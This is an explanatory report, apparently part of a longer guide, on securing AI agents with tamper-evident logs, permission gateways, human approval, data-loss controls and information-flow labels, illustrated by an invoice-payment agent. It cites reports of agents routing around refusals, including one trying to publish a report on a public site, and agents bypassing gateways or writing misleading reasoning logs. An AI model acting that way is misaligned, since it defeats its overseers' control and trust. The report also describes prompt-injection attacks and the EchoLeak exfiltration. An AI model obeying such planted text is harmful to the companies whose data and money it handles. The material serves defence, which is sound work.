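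Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries (just under 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is the expected 14 hashes.

The wholesaler could use such a proof to show supplier 2207 the record of its payment without revealing any other supplier's. A similar short calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. But a tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could alter the stored records and rebuild the tree, so its protection also depends on the lodged root.

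### Signatures, transparency logs and attestation

Anyone can calculate a hash, but only the holder of a private key can create a digital signature with it. If the gateway signs each record, an auditor can distinguish the gateway's records from ones that somebody typed in later. The agent must not have access to the key.

A person can also sign an approval. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone used a key from proof that a person intended the result. If Barrow signs the approval of the £4,180 draft, Barrow can hardly deny the signature later, but it is no better than a click on "approve" as evidence that Barrow checked the account number. More cryptography won't provide that evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend storing exactly what the approval screen displayed, which does help.

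A transparency log is an append-only log, often run by an independent operator, that issues receipts. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It lets anyone audit the logs and the organisations that issue certificates (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements about software and other products.

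Under this IETF standard, the wholesaler would sign a record and register it with the log's operator. The operator would return a receipt, a signed proof that the record is in the log, which anyone with the operator's public key could check offline. Everyone with access to the log must see the same sequence of entries, so the wholesaler couldn't show its auditor one history and its bank another. If a record was confidential, the wholesaler could register only its hash. The standard covers software supply chains, but Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' records too.

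Attestation provides evidence of which software wrote a record. Typically, a security chip in the gateway's machine calculates and signs a hash of the gateway program. The auditor compares this hash with that of the approved version. A mismatch means a different program was running.

Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that attestation is used to check whether a record is authentic, and transparency to check whether it existed as claimed. A company may need both, because a modified gateway could promptly register false records, and an approved gateway's records could disappear if nobody registered them.

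### What a tamper-evident record leaves unproved

These methods do not prove that the log contains every event. Microsoft's Copilot could have left the same gaps in a hash-chained log, and every hash would still have matched. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of software-based auditing. They suggest attesting the gateway as a partial remedy but have not built it. Even with attestation, the company would have to block every route around the gateway.

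An entry may also have been false from the start. Zhang and colleagues point out that a compromised agent could record misleading reasoning to hide its intent. A hash chain would preserve that reasoning unchanged. Anyone who takes over the recorder can also write false entries from then on.

An authentic and accurate record can describe an improper action. The record of the £4,180 draft could have a valid signature, a receipt and an attestation, and the money would still have gone to the wrong account.

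### Comparing two sets of records

The most practical way to find missing entries is to compare the agent's records with those of the receiving system. For example, the wholesaler could list every draft the agent's account created one morning and look for the matching gateway record for each one.

| Draft | Gateway | Accounting system |
|---|---|---|
| 5517 | £1,260 to supplier 1840 | £1,260 to supplier 1840 |
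| 5518 | £4,180 to supplier 2207, account ending 7702 | £4,180 to supplier 2207, account ending 7702 |
| 5519 | £905 to supplier 3112 | £905 to supplier 3112 |
| 5520 | No record | £2,950 to supplier 1840 |

Draft 5520 is the mismatch. The agent may have reached the accounting system by another route, someone else may have used its token, the gateway may have failed to save the record, or somebody may have deleted it.

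If the hash chain still matches the hash that the accountants received that evening, nobody has deleted the record since. The investigator can then check whether the identity provider issued an extra token that morning and which machine contacted the accounting system. Meanwhile, the wholesaler should block the payment.

The records of draft 5518 match, although it pays the wrong account. The comparison reveals missing and conflicting records, but not a mistake that both systems recorded accurately. To find this mistake, the wholesaler has to check the account number against its supplier register.

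It should also check that each gateway record has a matching draft, because a missing draft may mean that somebody deleted it. Different people should administer the two systems so that no one person can remove the same payment from both.

Software can check an agent's written reports in a similar way. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the tool-call log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But if the agent can edit the log, the log may be unreliable too.

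### How much proof is worth having

The system uses few computing resources. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for their full system, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. The wholesaler would store about 41 MB a year instead of 22 MB. These figures come from a prototype and mostly simulated events, but the true figures would have to be many times higher to matter to a small company.

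A hash chain makes a log more trustworthy only if someone checks it. The main burden is staff time, because somebody has to protect the signing keys, run the checks and investigate when one fails.

The simplest alternative is write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record for a set period. It is easy to understand and needs no keys. However, an outsider has to trust the company, or its storage provider, to have set it up properly. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to give outsiders more assurance:

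| Method | What a checker has to trust | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage with a hash chain | The company | Internal audits |
| Signed hashes sent to the other party | The signing key | Two companies that already exchange keys |
| Timestamping service or transparency log | The service's operator | Companies that can agree on an operator |
| Public blockchain | The continued running of the blockchain | Disputes between parties with no agreed operator |

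A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single company controls. Posting one hash for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The cheaper option is affordable, but businesses that already have a contract can usually name a neutral operator in it, so few of them should need a blockchain.

For the wholesaler, the evening email to the accountants and write-once storage managed by someone who doesn't run the agent seem sufficient. If its agent starts making deals with suppliers' agents, a timestamping service or transparency log would be worth the extra work, because each side might then accuse the other of rewriting its records. Either way, the wholesaler has to keep backups of the records themselves.

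## Limiting what an AI system can do

A reliable record helps the wholesaler find out that a payment went to the wrong account, but often only after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the wholesaler has to limit in advance what the agent can do. The limits need to be outside the model, because hidden text in an invoice can lead the model to ignore its instructions.

### The confused deputy

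In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

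Surapani and colleagues show how the same problem occurs with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Unlike Hardy's user, who gives the program a command, the attacker only supplies a document for the agent to read, and whether the agent complies depends partly on chance.

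The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries published in May 2026, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checked the agent's permissions only at installation. An attacker who compromises a minor tool used by the agent can then change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action.

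### Three sets of permissions

An agent should be able to take an action only if the person it works for may take it, the agent itself may take it, and the task needs it:

permitted actions = person ∩ agent ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. For the invoice agent, when Barrow asks it to process the overnight invoices, the rule works like this:

| Action | Barrow may | Agent may | Task needs it | Result |
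|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up supplier 2207 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Draft a payment for an overnight invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Draft a payment for an invoice from last month | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open an overnight invoice marked for directors only | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Release a payment | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read the payroll | No | No | No | Refused |

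The directors' invoice is the confused deputy case. The agent can open this invoice because the agent also works for the finance manager, so if the system checked only the agent's rights, Barrow could see the invoice. For last month's invoice, only the limit in the task column prevents the draft.

When the agent runs on a schedule, there is no user whose permissions can limit its own. The wholesaler should therefore give it fewer permissions in those runs, for example by letting it read and match invoices overnight but not draft anything until a clerk arrives.

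Someone other than the model should fill in the task column, because hidden text could influence what the model writes. The invoice run is the same job every day, so a person can write its limits once and reuse them.

### One refused tool call

Suppose the wholesaler adds a rule allowing payments only to the account number in the supplier register. The agent reads an invoice with hidden text and tries to pay the account ending 7702.

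1. **Request.** The agent software asks the gateway to call `draft_payment` for supplier 2207, with £4,180 and the account ending 7702.
2. **Identity.** The gateway checks the token. It is genuine and unexpired, and it names `invoice-agent` acting for `t.barrow`.
3. **Policy.** The gateway finds the rules for this tool. Barrow may request drafts, the agent may create them, and the amount is below £10,000. The gateway then looks up the supplier in the register and finds an account ending 3391.
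4. **Decision.** The gateway refuses the call and returns an error with the reason. The request never reaches the accounting system.
5. **Record.** The gateway writes a log entry:

`09:14:05 REFUSED draft_payment, invoice-agent for t.barrow, supplier 2207, £4,180, account 7702, payment rule 5: account differs from register`

The gateway did not have to recognise the hidden text as an attack, and it would have refused a mistaken request in the same way. But it has to look up the account number itself rather than rely on the model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle with an enforcement point that accepts facts only from real tool results and users' messages, never from the model's output.

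An agent that is refused permission may look for another route. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on with a different approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Repeated refusals should therefore raise an alert. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

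According to Surapani and colleagues, a check in the receiving system is hard to bypass but has little information about the task, and moving it closer to the model gives it more information but makes it easier to bypass. The wholesaler would do best to enforce the register rule in both the gateway and the accounting system, if the software allows it.

Kodathala, whose test agents bypassed a gateway by using their built-in tools, suggests three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for such tools. A better one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all credentials on the gateway, so that calls made by another route lack the credentials to log in.

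### Limits on tools, details and totals

A list of allowed tools is the simplest limit. The invoice agent needs tools to search the mailbox, open attachments, look up suppliers, check past payments and draft new ones, and the gateway can block calls to any other tool.

Limiting an agent to even a rough list of tools can make attacks less likely to succeed. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates results from AgentDojo, a common test that gives agents simulated office, banking and travel tasks and hides attackers' instructions in what they read. In one defence, a model used the task description to pick the relevant tools before the agent started. Attacks then succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence. With another defence, which marked outside text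 as untrusted, attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time. The agent used a model from 2024, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

A list of allowed tools fails when one of those tools is enough to do the damage, as `draft_payment` is, or when one is too general. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which is roughly the same as allowing everything. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious add-on can also replace a trusted tool with a tampered version under the same name, so the list should specify approved versions as well as names.

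Checks on arguments, the details filled in for each call, are more precise. The £10,000 ceiling and the register rule are both examples. However, someone can split a £40,000 fraud into five invoices of £8,000 to stay under the ceiling, and a draft payment can have the correct account number but be for goods that never arrived. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, Yu and colleagues' agent sent an injected payment to someone the account holder had paid before, which the policy allowed.

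Spending caps limit how much a fraudster can take by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, but they have to leave room for normal business. The wholesaler makes about 48 payments each working day. If the average is £2,100, the agent drafts roughly £100,000 a day. A daily cap of £150,000 would still allow five fraudulent drafts of just under £10,000 each. A separate, much lower cap on payments to recently added accounts would be more useful, since fraudsters usually need a new account.

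Rate caps limit how many calls an agent can make in a given period. They also stop loops in which agents keep handing a task back and forth. Kodathala's gateway counts only the calls it permits, so an attacker can't use up the cap with refused requests. But permitted calls can still use it up, which also stops the agent's legitimate work.

### Limits on time, workspace and network

Permissions should end when the task does. In the earlier example, the agent's permission to draft payments lasted until 09:43. If Barrow finished at 09:31, the agent could still have drafted payments for another 12 minutes unless the software withdrew the permission at the end of the run. A permission with a short lifetime can also expire halfway through a long task, so that the agent has to request it again.

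Setting access to expire has no effect if a system keeps using old permission decisions. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent gets broad access at start-up and relies on stored permission decisions. An attacker who compromises its scheduling add-on can then use account functions that should require a new check each time.

A sandbox is an isolated workspace in which a program can reach only certain files and resources. It is especially useful for a coding agent, which could otherwise read or delete anything on a developer's machine. Pirch and colleagues found that IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through an MCP server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which removes most such gaps. But a sandbox doesn't check whether a payment is proper, so it provides little protection for an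 invoice agent whose important actions take place in the accounting system.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users may get tired of this and switch the sandbox off.

A network allowlist names the addresses that an agent may contact. It has to cover every channel, including commands, add-ons and messaging, or the agent can use one that isn't restricted. An approved address can also be too broad. Sending code to a company's private repository on a code-sharing site is routine, but sending it to a public repository on the same site could be a serious leak. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code therefore takes into account whether the destination is public or private.

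### Human approval and fatigue

Human approval can catch problems that no written rule covers, but only if the reviewer is paying attention. NIST compares excessive approval requests to an attack in which a criminal sends login prompts to someone's phone until they tap "approve". An agent that asks too often can likewise lead people to approve requests without checking them.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the requests are probably harmless. It also reports a direct test of attention, in which a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

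Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each tool call, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the check would have allowed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the total to only 89.6%.

The testers were working on somebody else's test project, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automatic check the default. But other studies had similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts in which an agent was overreaching. In an initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions case by case.

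*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105, including 80 in which users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

It seems better to ask people for approval less often, and about things they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its individual requests. The wholesaler could ask Barrow to approve the drafts that match the register as one list, and to examine new suppliers and unusual amounts separately. For each of these, Surapani and colleagues would show which documents influenced the request, and let Barrow change the details or approve it for that one time only.

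Fixed limits are still needed alongside the automatic check, because the check is also a model and can make mistakes. An improved version still missed 7% of attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate should be lower in normal use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The Five Eyes guidance and its critics

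The May 2026 guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, the company checks permissions only at start-up, or fails to separate agents from one another.
- **Behaviour:** the agent finds harmful shortcuts, misleads people or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** one error or compromised component spreads through connected agents and tools.
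- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

Each agent should have its own identity, minimal privileges and credentials that expire when the job ends. A central service should check every request. Agents must not change their own privileges, and when uncertain, they should stop and refer the matter to a person. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and these should include actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The company should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

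The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be dropped instead of automated. It prioritises containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency until standards mature. It gives no measurements of how well its controls work.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, argues that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many fields, and that agents are valuable because they are autonomous and adaptable. A company that uses them only for trivial work would lose much of that value. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic approval submit about 25% more code changes. But this may be because more productive teams were quicker to adopt it, and both Amazon and Anthropic profit when customers give agents more to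 do.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because AWS also wants fixed controls outside the model and wants people to make the decisions on financial transactions. AWS would start by requiring human approval for high-consequence actions but not routine ones, and would compare the agent's recommendations with people's decisions. Where the agent's record is good, people would review its actions afterwards instead of approving them in advance. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend expanding autonomy in stages.

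Whether the guidance permits the agent depends on what counts as a low-risk task. Paying suppliers is sensitive work, but an agent can do limited harm if it can only draft payments to accounts already in the register, below a ceiling and subject to approval. The wholesaler could reasonably judge the risk by what the agent can do under these limits. A strict reading of the guidance would still rule the agent out, because invoices and bank details are sensitive data.

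### What experiments have found

Researchers have begun to measure how much protection such limits give and how much useful work they prevent. Most of the tests below use AgentDojo.

Progent, a 2025 system, checks the name and details of every tool call against written rules. In its automatic version, a model writes the rules for each user request and ordinary code enforces them. In NOMOS, a model turns a company's written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work, and ordinary code tests and enforces them. Kodathala's gateway allows payments only to known payees. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports the Progent developers' results, and Yu and colleagues reran Progent alongside their own system.

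| System and test | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, developers' test | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% | Model calls for each task |
| Progent, banking, run by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% to 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% | Model calls for each task |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% to 0% | 79.2% to 70.8% | Microseconds per decision |
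| Kodathala's gateway, banking, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% to 0% | 100% to 80% | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision |

The limits stopped nearly all the attacks but usually reduced the amount of work completed. The size of that reduction is uncertain because the tests were small. Yu and colleagues' comparison used only 16 ordinary banking tasks, and the drop for NOMOS could be due to chance. In Kodathala's test, the gateway's drop came from one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

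In the re-run, 12 of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill. Neither request included the payee's account number, so rules based on the request could not specify it. NOMOS allowed payments only to parties that the user had named or paid before. This stopped the attacks but also blocked a legitimate payment whose account number appeared only in the bill.

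The invoice agent has the same problem, because an invoice's author can change the account number on it. For existing suppliers, the agent can use the account number in the supplier register, which the invoice's author cannot change. For a new supplier, a member of staff has to check the bank details and add them to the register first.

Rules can also be wrong. When Yu and colleagues converted an airline's customer service policy into rules, only 10 of 79 candidates passed their checks. One faulty rule required customers to prove their identity before any action, which blocked the lookups needed to identify them. With these 10 rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, without reducing the number of tasks completed.

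A model that judges each call an agent proposes can block many harmless calls along with harmful ones. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), one such system reduced attacks only by stopping 78% of all proposed calls. A lighter one stopped 12% of calls and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 30 in 949 runs, which was not a clear improvement overall.

Newer models resist many of these attacks unaided. In Kodathala's banking test, no attacks succeeded against either model before he added the gateway, so the gateway reduced useful work without lowering the attack success rate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks against its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without additional safeguards.

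External limits are still necessary because a model cannot reliably work out who has which rights from the text it reads, whereas a gateway can look them up. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios based on documented failures of agents, such as a stranger giving orders that only the owner should give. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The gateway blocked every dangerous call, as expected, because its policy did not let that caller use those tools.

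### When nobody can list the steps in advance

Least privilege is fairly easy for the invoice agent because its steps hardly vary. It is much harder for an agent asked to find out why a website is slow. The cause might be in the code, the database or a supplier's system, and nobody knows which tools the agent will need until it has started looking. If the company grants too little access, the agent gets stuck or keeps asking for permission. Granting everything the agent might need gives it access that is mostly unnecessary in any particular run.

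The targets of an action can be as unpredictable as the tools. *ActGov* (2026) points out that agents often have to get these targets from outside material while ignoring malicious instructions in the same material. For example, an agent asked to reply to everyone who complained this week has to find the addresses in the complaints, which may also contain hidden instructions.

One partial solution is to give an AI system little access at first and add more as the task requires it. The July 2026 version of MCP supports this by letting an agent request wider access when a tool refuses a call because the agent lacks permission. A person or program still has to decide whether to grant each request, so the method works best when ordinary code can decide most cases.

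Past runs can show which limits are practical. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on recorded sessions before using them, and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs. The wholesaler could do the same with a month of its agent's logs. This would reveal rules that block normal work, but if the logs contain no attacks, it would not show whether the rules are strict enough to stop one.

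### What remains unsolved

In their September 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a dependable way to turn a request in ordinary language into precise limits. People can check a proposed set of permissions, but a version simple enough for them to understand may be too vague for software to enforce. No standard ensures that every tool call passes through an independent check, whichever products a company uses.

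Complicated rules may take too long to check. The review estimates that checking the purpose of a call and the source of its details could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, far longer than the simple checks in the experiments. At 100 milliseconds per call, these checks would add only 1.3 seconds to the invoice agent's 13 calls. The delay matters more for agents that make hundreds of calls while someone waits.

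A coding agent that installs a package or connects to a new MCP server may gain abilities that nobody considered when approving its permissions. The review suggests tying credentials to the agent's exact configuration, so that any significant change requires new approval. Until products support this, a company can prevent agents from installing anything outside a sandbox.

The largest gap is in controlling combinations of permitted steps. The review compares ten families of methods, and each at best partly limits what an agent can learn by combining information from several sources. The wholesaler can cap the total value of payments, but there is no comparable total for information, because two facts that are harmless separately can together reveal a secret.

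## Limiting what an AI system can read and pass on

Caps and approvals limit what an agent can change, but a confidential file can leak without any change to the company's systems. Leaks are also harder to undo than wrong changes. A clerk can reject a wrong payment draft, but the company can't take back a salary list once someone has read it. Once text enters a model's input, the model can include it in any later answer, email or web search.

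### Files that were open but unnoticed

Many workplace assistants search with the permissions of the employee who asks. According to Microsoft, Copilot shows only company data that the user has permission to view. This guarantee is useful, but it depends on the permissions being set correctly.

Employees can often open files they don't need, a problem security staff call oversharing. It used to do limited harm because an employee had to know that a file existed and where to look. An AI assistant can search everything the employee can open and summarise what it finds in seconds. If someone asks it what the managers earn, the answer may come from a spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake years ago.

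An agent can inherit its user's permissions. Dominik Angerer, head of the software company Storyblok, says in IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential* that most people he knows of log an agent in as themselves. An agent with its own account can also have too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

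Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent worked with all of Barrow's permissions. The numbers here are invented.

| Location | Items Barrow can open | Items one invoice run needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | 9,000 | 3 |
| Supplier register | 1,400 | 3 |
| Payment history | 12,000 | 30 |
| Finance team folders | 6,000 | 0 |
| Folders open to all staff | 25,000 | 0 |
| Files shared through old links | 600 | 0 |
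| **Total** | **54,000** | **36** |

The run needs one item in 1,500. The old links might include one to a redundancy plan whose figures a director once asked Barrow to check. Barrow has probably forgotten it, but the agent could still find it, and someone could use hidden text in an invoice to request it.

If the agent has its own account, limited to the first three locations, it can reach 22,400 items, not including the redundancy plan. The gateway could narrow this further to the overnight messages and the suppliers named in them. Limiting access this way is much harder for a chat assistant, because nobody knows in advance what employees will ask, so the company has to control each step between the stored file and the answer.

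### From the index to the search result

To make files searchable, the software typically splits them into passages and stores copies of these in an index. A passage can therefore remain in the index after somebody has deleted the original file or restricted access to it.

The main control at this stage is to clean up permissions before indexing. Microsoft offers a policy that limits a site to one group, even if other people had earlier permissions or a shared link. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) also recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole sites from Copilot. But a clean-up goes out of date as staff share more files, so the company has to repeat it.

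The next control is a permission check during the search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to do this, using an insurance officer who may see one claim but not another:

- The index can store access rights with each passage and filter by them. Most products support this, but a change in permissions means updating every affected passage, and until then the filter uses the old rights.
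- Separate stores for different groups give the strongest protection. They also require duplicate copies, and the number of stores grows quickly as groups overlap.
- The software can search everything and remove forbidden passages afterwards. This is the easiest method to build and the weakest, because a single faulty filter lets the passages through to the model.

The insurance example combines all three, with a separate store for the most restricted material. The wholesaler could similarly keep payroll and personnel files in a separate store and filter the rest by user.

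Here too, ordinary code is better than a language model at checking permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a filter that uses language models to enforce access by job role, and the filter was right 85% of the time on made-up roles and a set of documents. A filter with that accuracy may be useful as an extra check, but it is far too unreliable to be the only one.

### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

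Some files should stay out of an AI system even when the employee using it is allowed to read them. A sensitivity label is a mark, such as "Confidential", that stays attached to a file or email. Data loss prevention (DLP) software applies rules about where sensitive content may go. A DLP rule can stop Copilot from using anything labelled "Confidential". Microsoft also describes a kind of rule that blocks prompts containing information such as debit card numbers.

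A label on its own may not stop Copilot from summarising a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises companies to check whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule covers Copilot and what usage rights the label grants. If the label encrypts the file, Copilot can summarise it only when the user has the right to extract its content as well as view it.

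Microsoft's label rules have had gaps in coverage. The rule for emails applies only to those sent on or after 1 January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* explains that the rules for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files did not cover every storage location until an update that Microsoft scheduled for April to June 2026. The rules also miss sensitive files that have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control for these files in Cowork, one of its AI products, and estimates a January 2027 release.

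Even when an access rule works, the AI system can reveal that a file exists. Bertram warns that citations and titles still leak, and a title like "Redundancy plan, northern depot" reveals a lot. Files that users upload with a prompt can also bypass the rule.

Masking replaces only the sensitive values before the text reaches the model, so it is more precise than blocking a whole file. The invoice agent could work with codes in place of account numbers, since the gateway can restore the real numbers when it checks them against the supplier register. Masking fails when the software doesn't recognise a sensitive value, for example in a poor scan, or when the remaining text still identifies someone.

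### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

In early 2026, a DLP rule of this kind failed in Copilot Chat. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to its 3 February advisory, quoted by Office365ITPros. Other folders appeared unaffected. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January.

The permission check still worked. Microsoft told the BBC that the user had written the emails, according to the news portal GMX. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* includes Microsoft's statement that nobody saw anything they weren't authorised to see. The fault also affected NHS England, which said that no patient information was exposed.

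By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a configuration update to fix the fault. When Office365ITPros then tested Copilot with a labelled message about a fictitious project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft had not said whether the fault had always existed or came from a recent change.

The direct harm was probably small, since people were mostly seeing their own emails. But companies had set a rule that wasn't working, even though the settings showed it as active. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder for Microsoft to test. Customers can include Sent Items in their own monthly tests by putting a labelled dummy message in each folder and asking Copilot about it.

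### Answers, memory and logs

An AI system's answer can contain the same secrets as its sources, so it needs protection too. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that, since 1 July 2026, files created by Copilot have inherited the highest sensitivity label among the data it used. When Kusenberg tested this with invented data about a company takeover, Copilot produced a Word report already marked "Highly Confidential". The feature can only copy existing labels, so it would not protect a report based on an unlabelled salary list.

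Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* notes that prompts, responses and citations form an activity history. Administrators can search this history and set how long it is retained. Deleting a salary list doesn't necessarily delete figures from it that Copilot quoted in a response, so the history needs the same restricted access as the stored text of an agent's runs.

Agents with a memory can also reuse stored text in later tasks without any record of where it came from. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number, and pays it on Tuesday, when nothing marks the number as coming from a stranger. The paper's system keeps a security label with each stored result. The model that plans the next task receives only a description of the result, not its text.

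### Text that goes to a model provider

Unless a company runs the model itself, everything in the model's input goes to an outside provider. *ARBITER* notes that running a model locally avoids this but rules out the larger hosted models. A company that uses a hosted model relies largely on its contract with the provider to control what happens to the data. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, whether it may train models on them, which of its staff can read them and which subcontractors receive them.

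Under its terms for Copilot, Microsoft doesn't train foundation models (the general-purpose models behind such products) on prompts, responses or the company data that Copilot retrieves. UWGB's *Microsoft Copilot*, a university help page, adds that Microsoft acts as a data processor, meaning it handles the data only on the customer's instructions.

One product can fall under several sets of terms. When Copilot Chat searches the web, it sends a query to Bing, which handles data under different terms. Microsoft acts there as an independent data controller, with its own legal responsibility for how it uses the data. If the query includes a customer's name, Bing receives the name under those terms. A company should therefore check the terms for each feature and switch off any feature whose terms it can't accept.

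A contract also can't prevent a break-in at the provider, and it doesn't cover staff who paste text into personal accounts, so the most reliable protection is to send less data.

### EchoLeak

Permissions and contracts don't stop an outsider from using the assistant to get data out. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions, and Copilot might later retrieve it along with internal files. Copilot could then send internal information to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything.

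The permission check worked here as well, because Copilot read only what the employee could read. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how three other safeguards failed. The classifier for detecting prompt injection didn't flag the email as an attack, and the filter for external links missed some kinds of link. A browser policy restricted where Copilot's page could load content from, but it allowed addresses through which data could still leave.

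Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In the GCVE vulnerability database's public record, Microsoft classifies the flaw as a failure to make output safe before another component uses it. This suggests that the patch changed how Copilot's answers were handled, though the record doesn't describe the patch. Microsoft hosts the service, so customers presumably had nothing to install. Ravia believes no customer setting could have prevented the attack, and reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

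Aim seems right that an email from outside should not be able to direct the model to internal data, though the company sells protection against such attacks. Microsoft now documents a setting that keeps external emails out of Copilot's answers. The setting suits many chat assistants but not the invoice agent.

Fixing one flaw also doesn't prevent others. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reports that researchers found another way to extract company files and login codes about a year later. A more general defence would control where information can go, regardless of how an attacker words the request.

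### Following information from source to recipient

Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking the origin and permitted destinations of content separately from who gave authority to whom. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, tracks content by giving each item a label. Anything made from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels, and the system may send it only to recipients cleared for that combination.

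The label can simply be a list of permitted readers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, give the example of one document open to A, B and C and another open to B, C and D. Only B and C may read a text based on both. In general,

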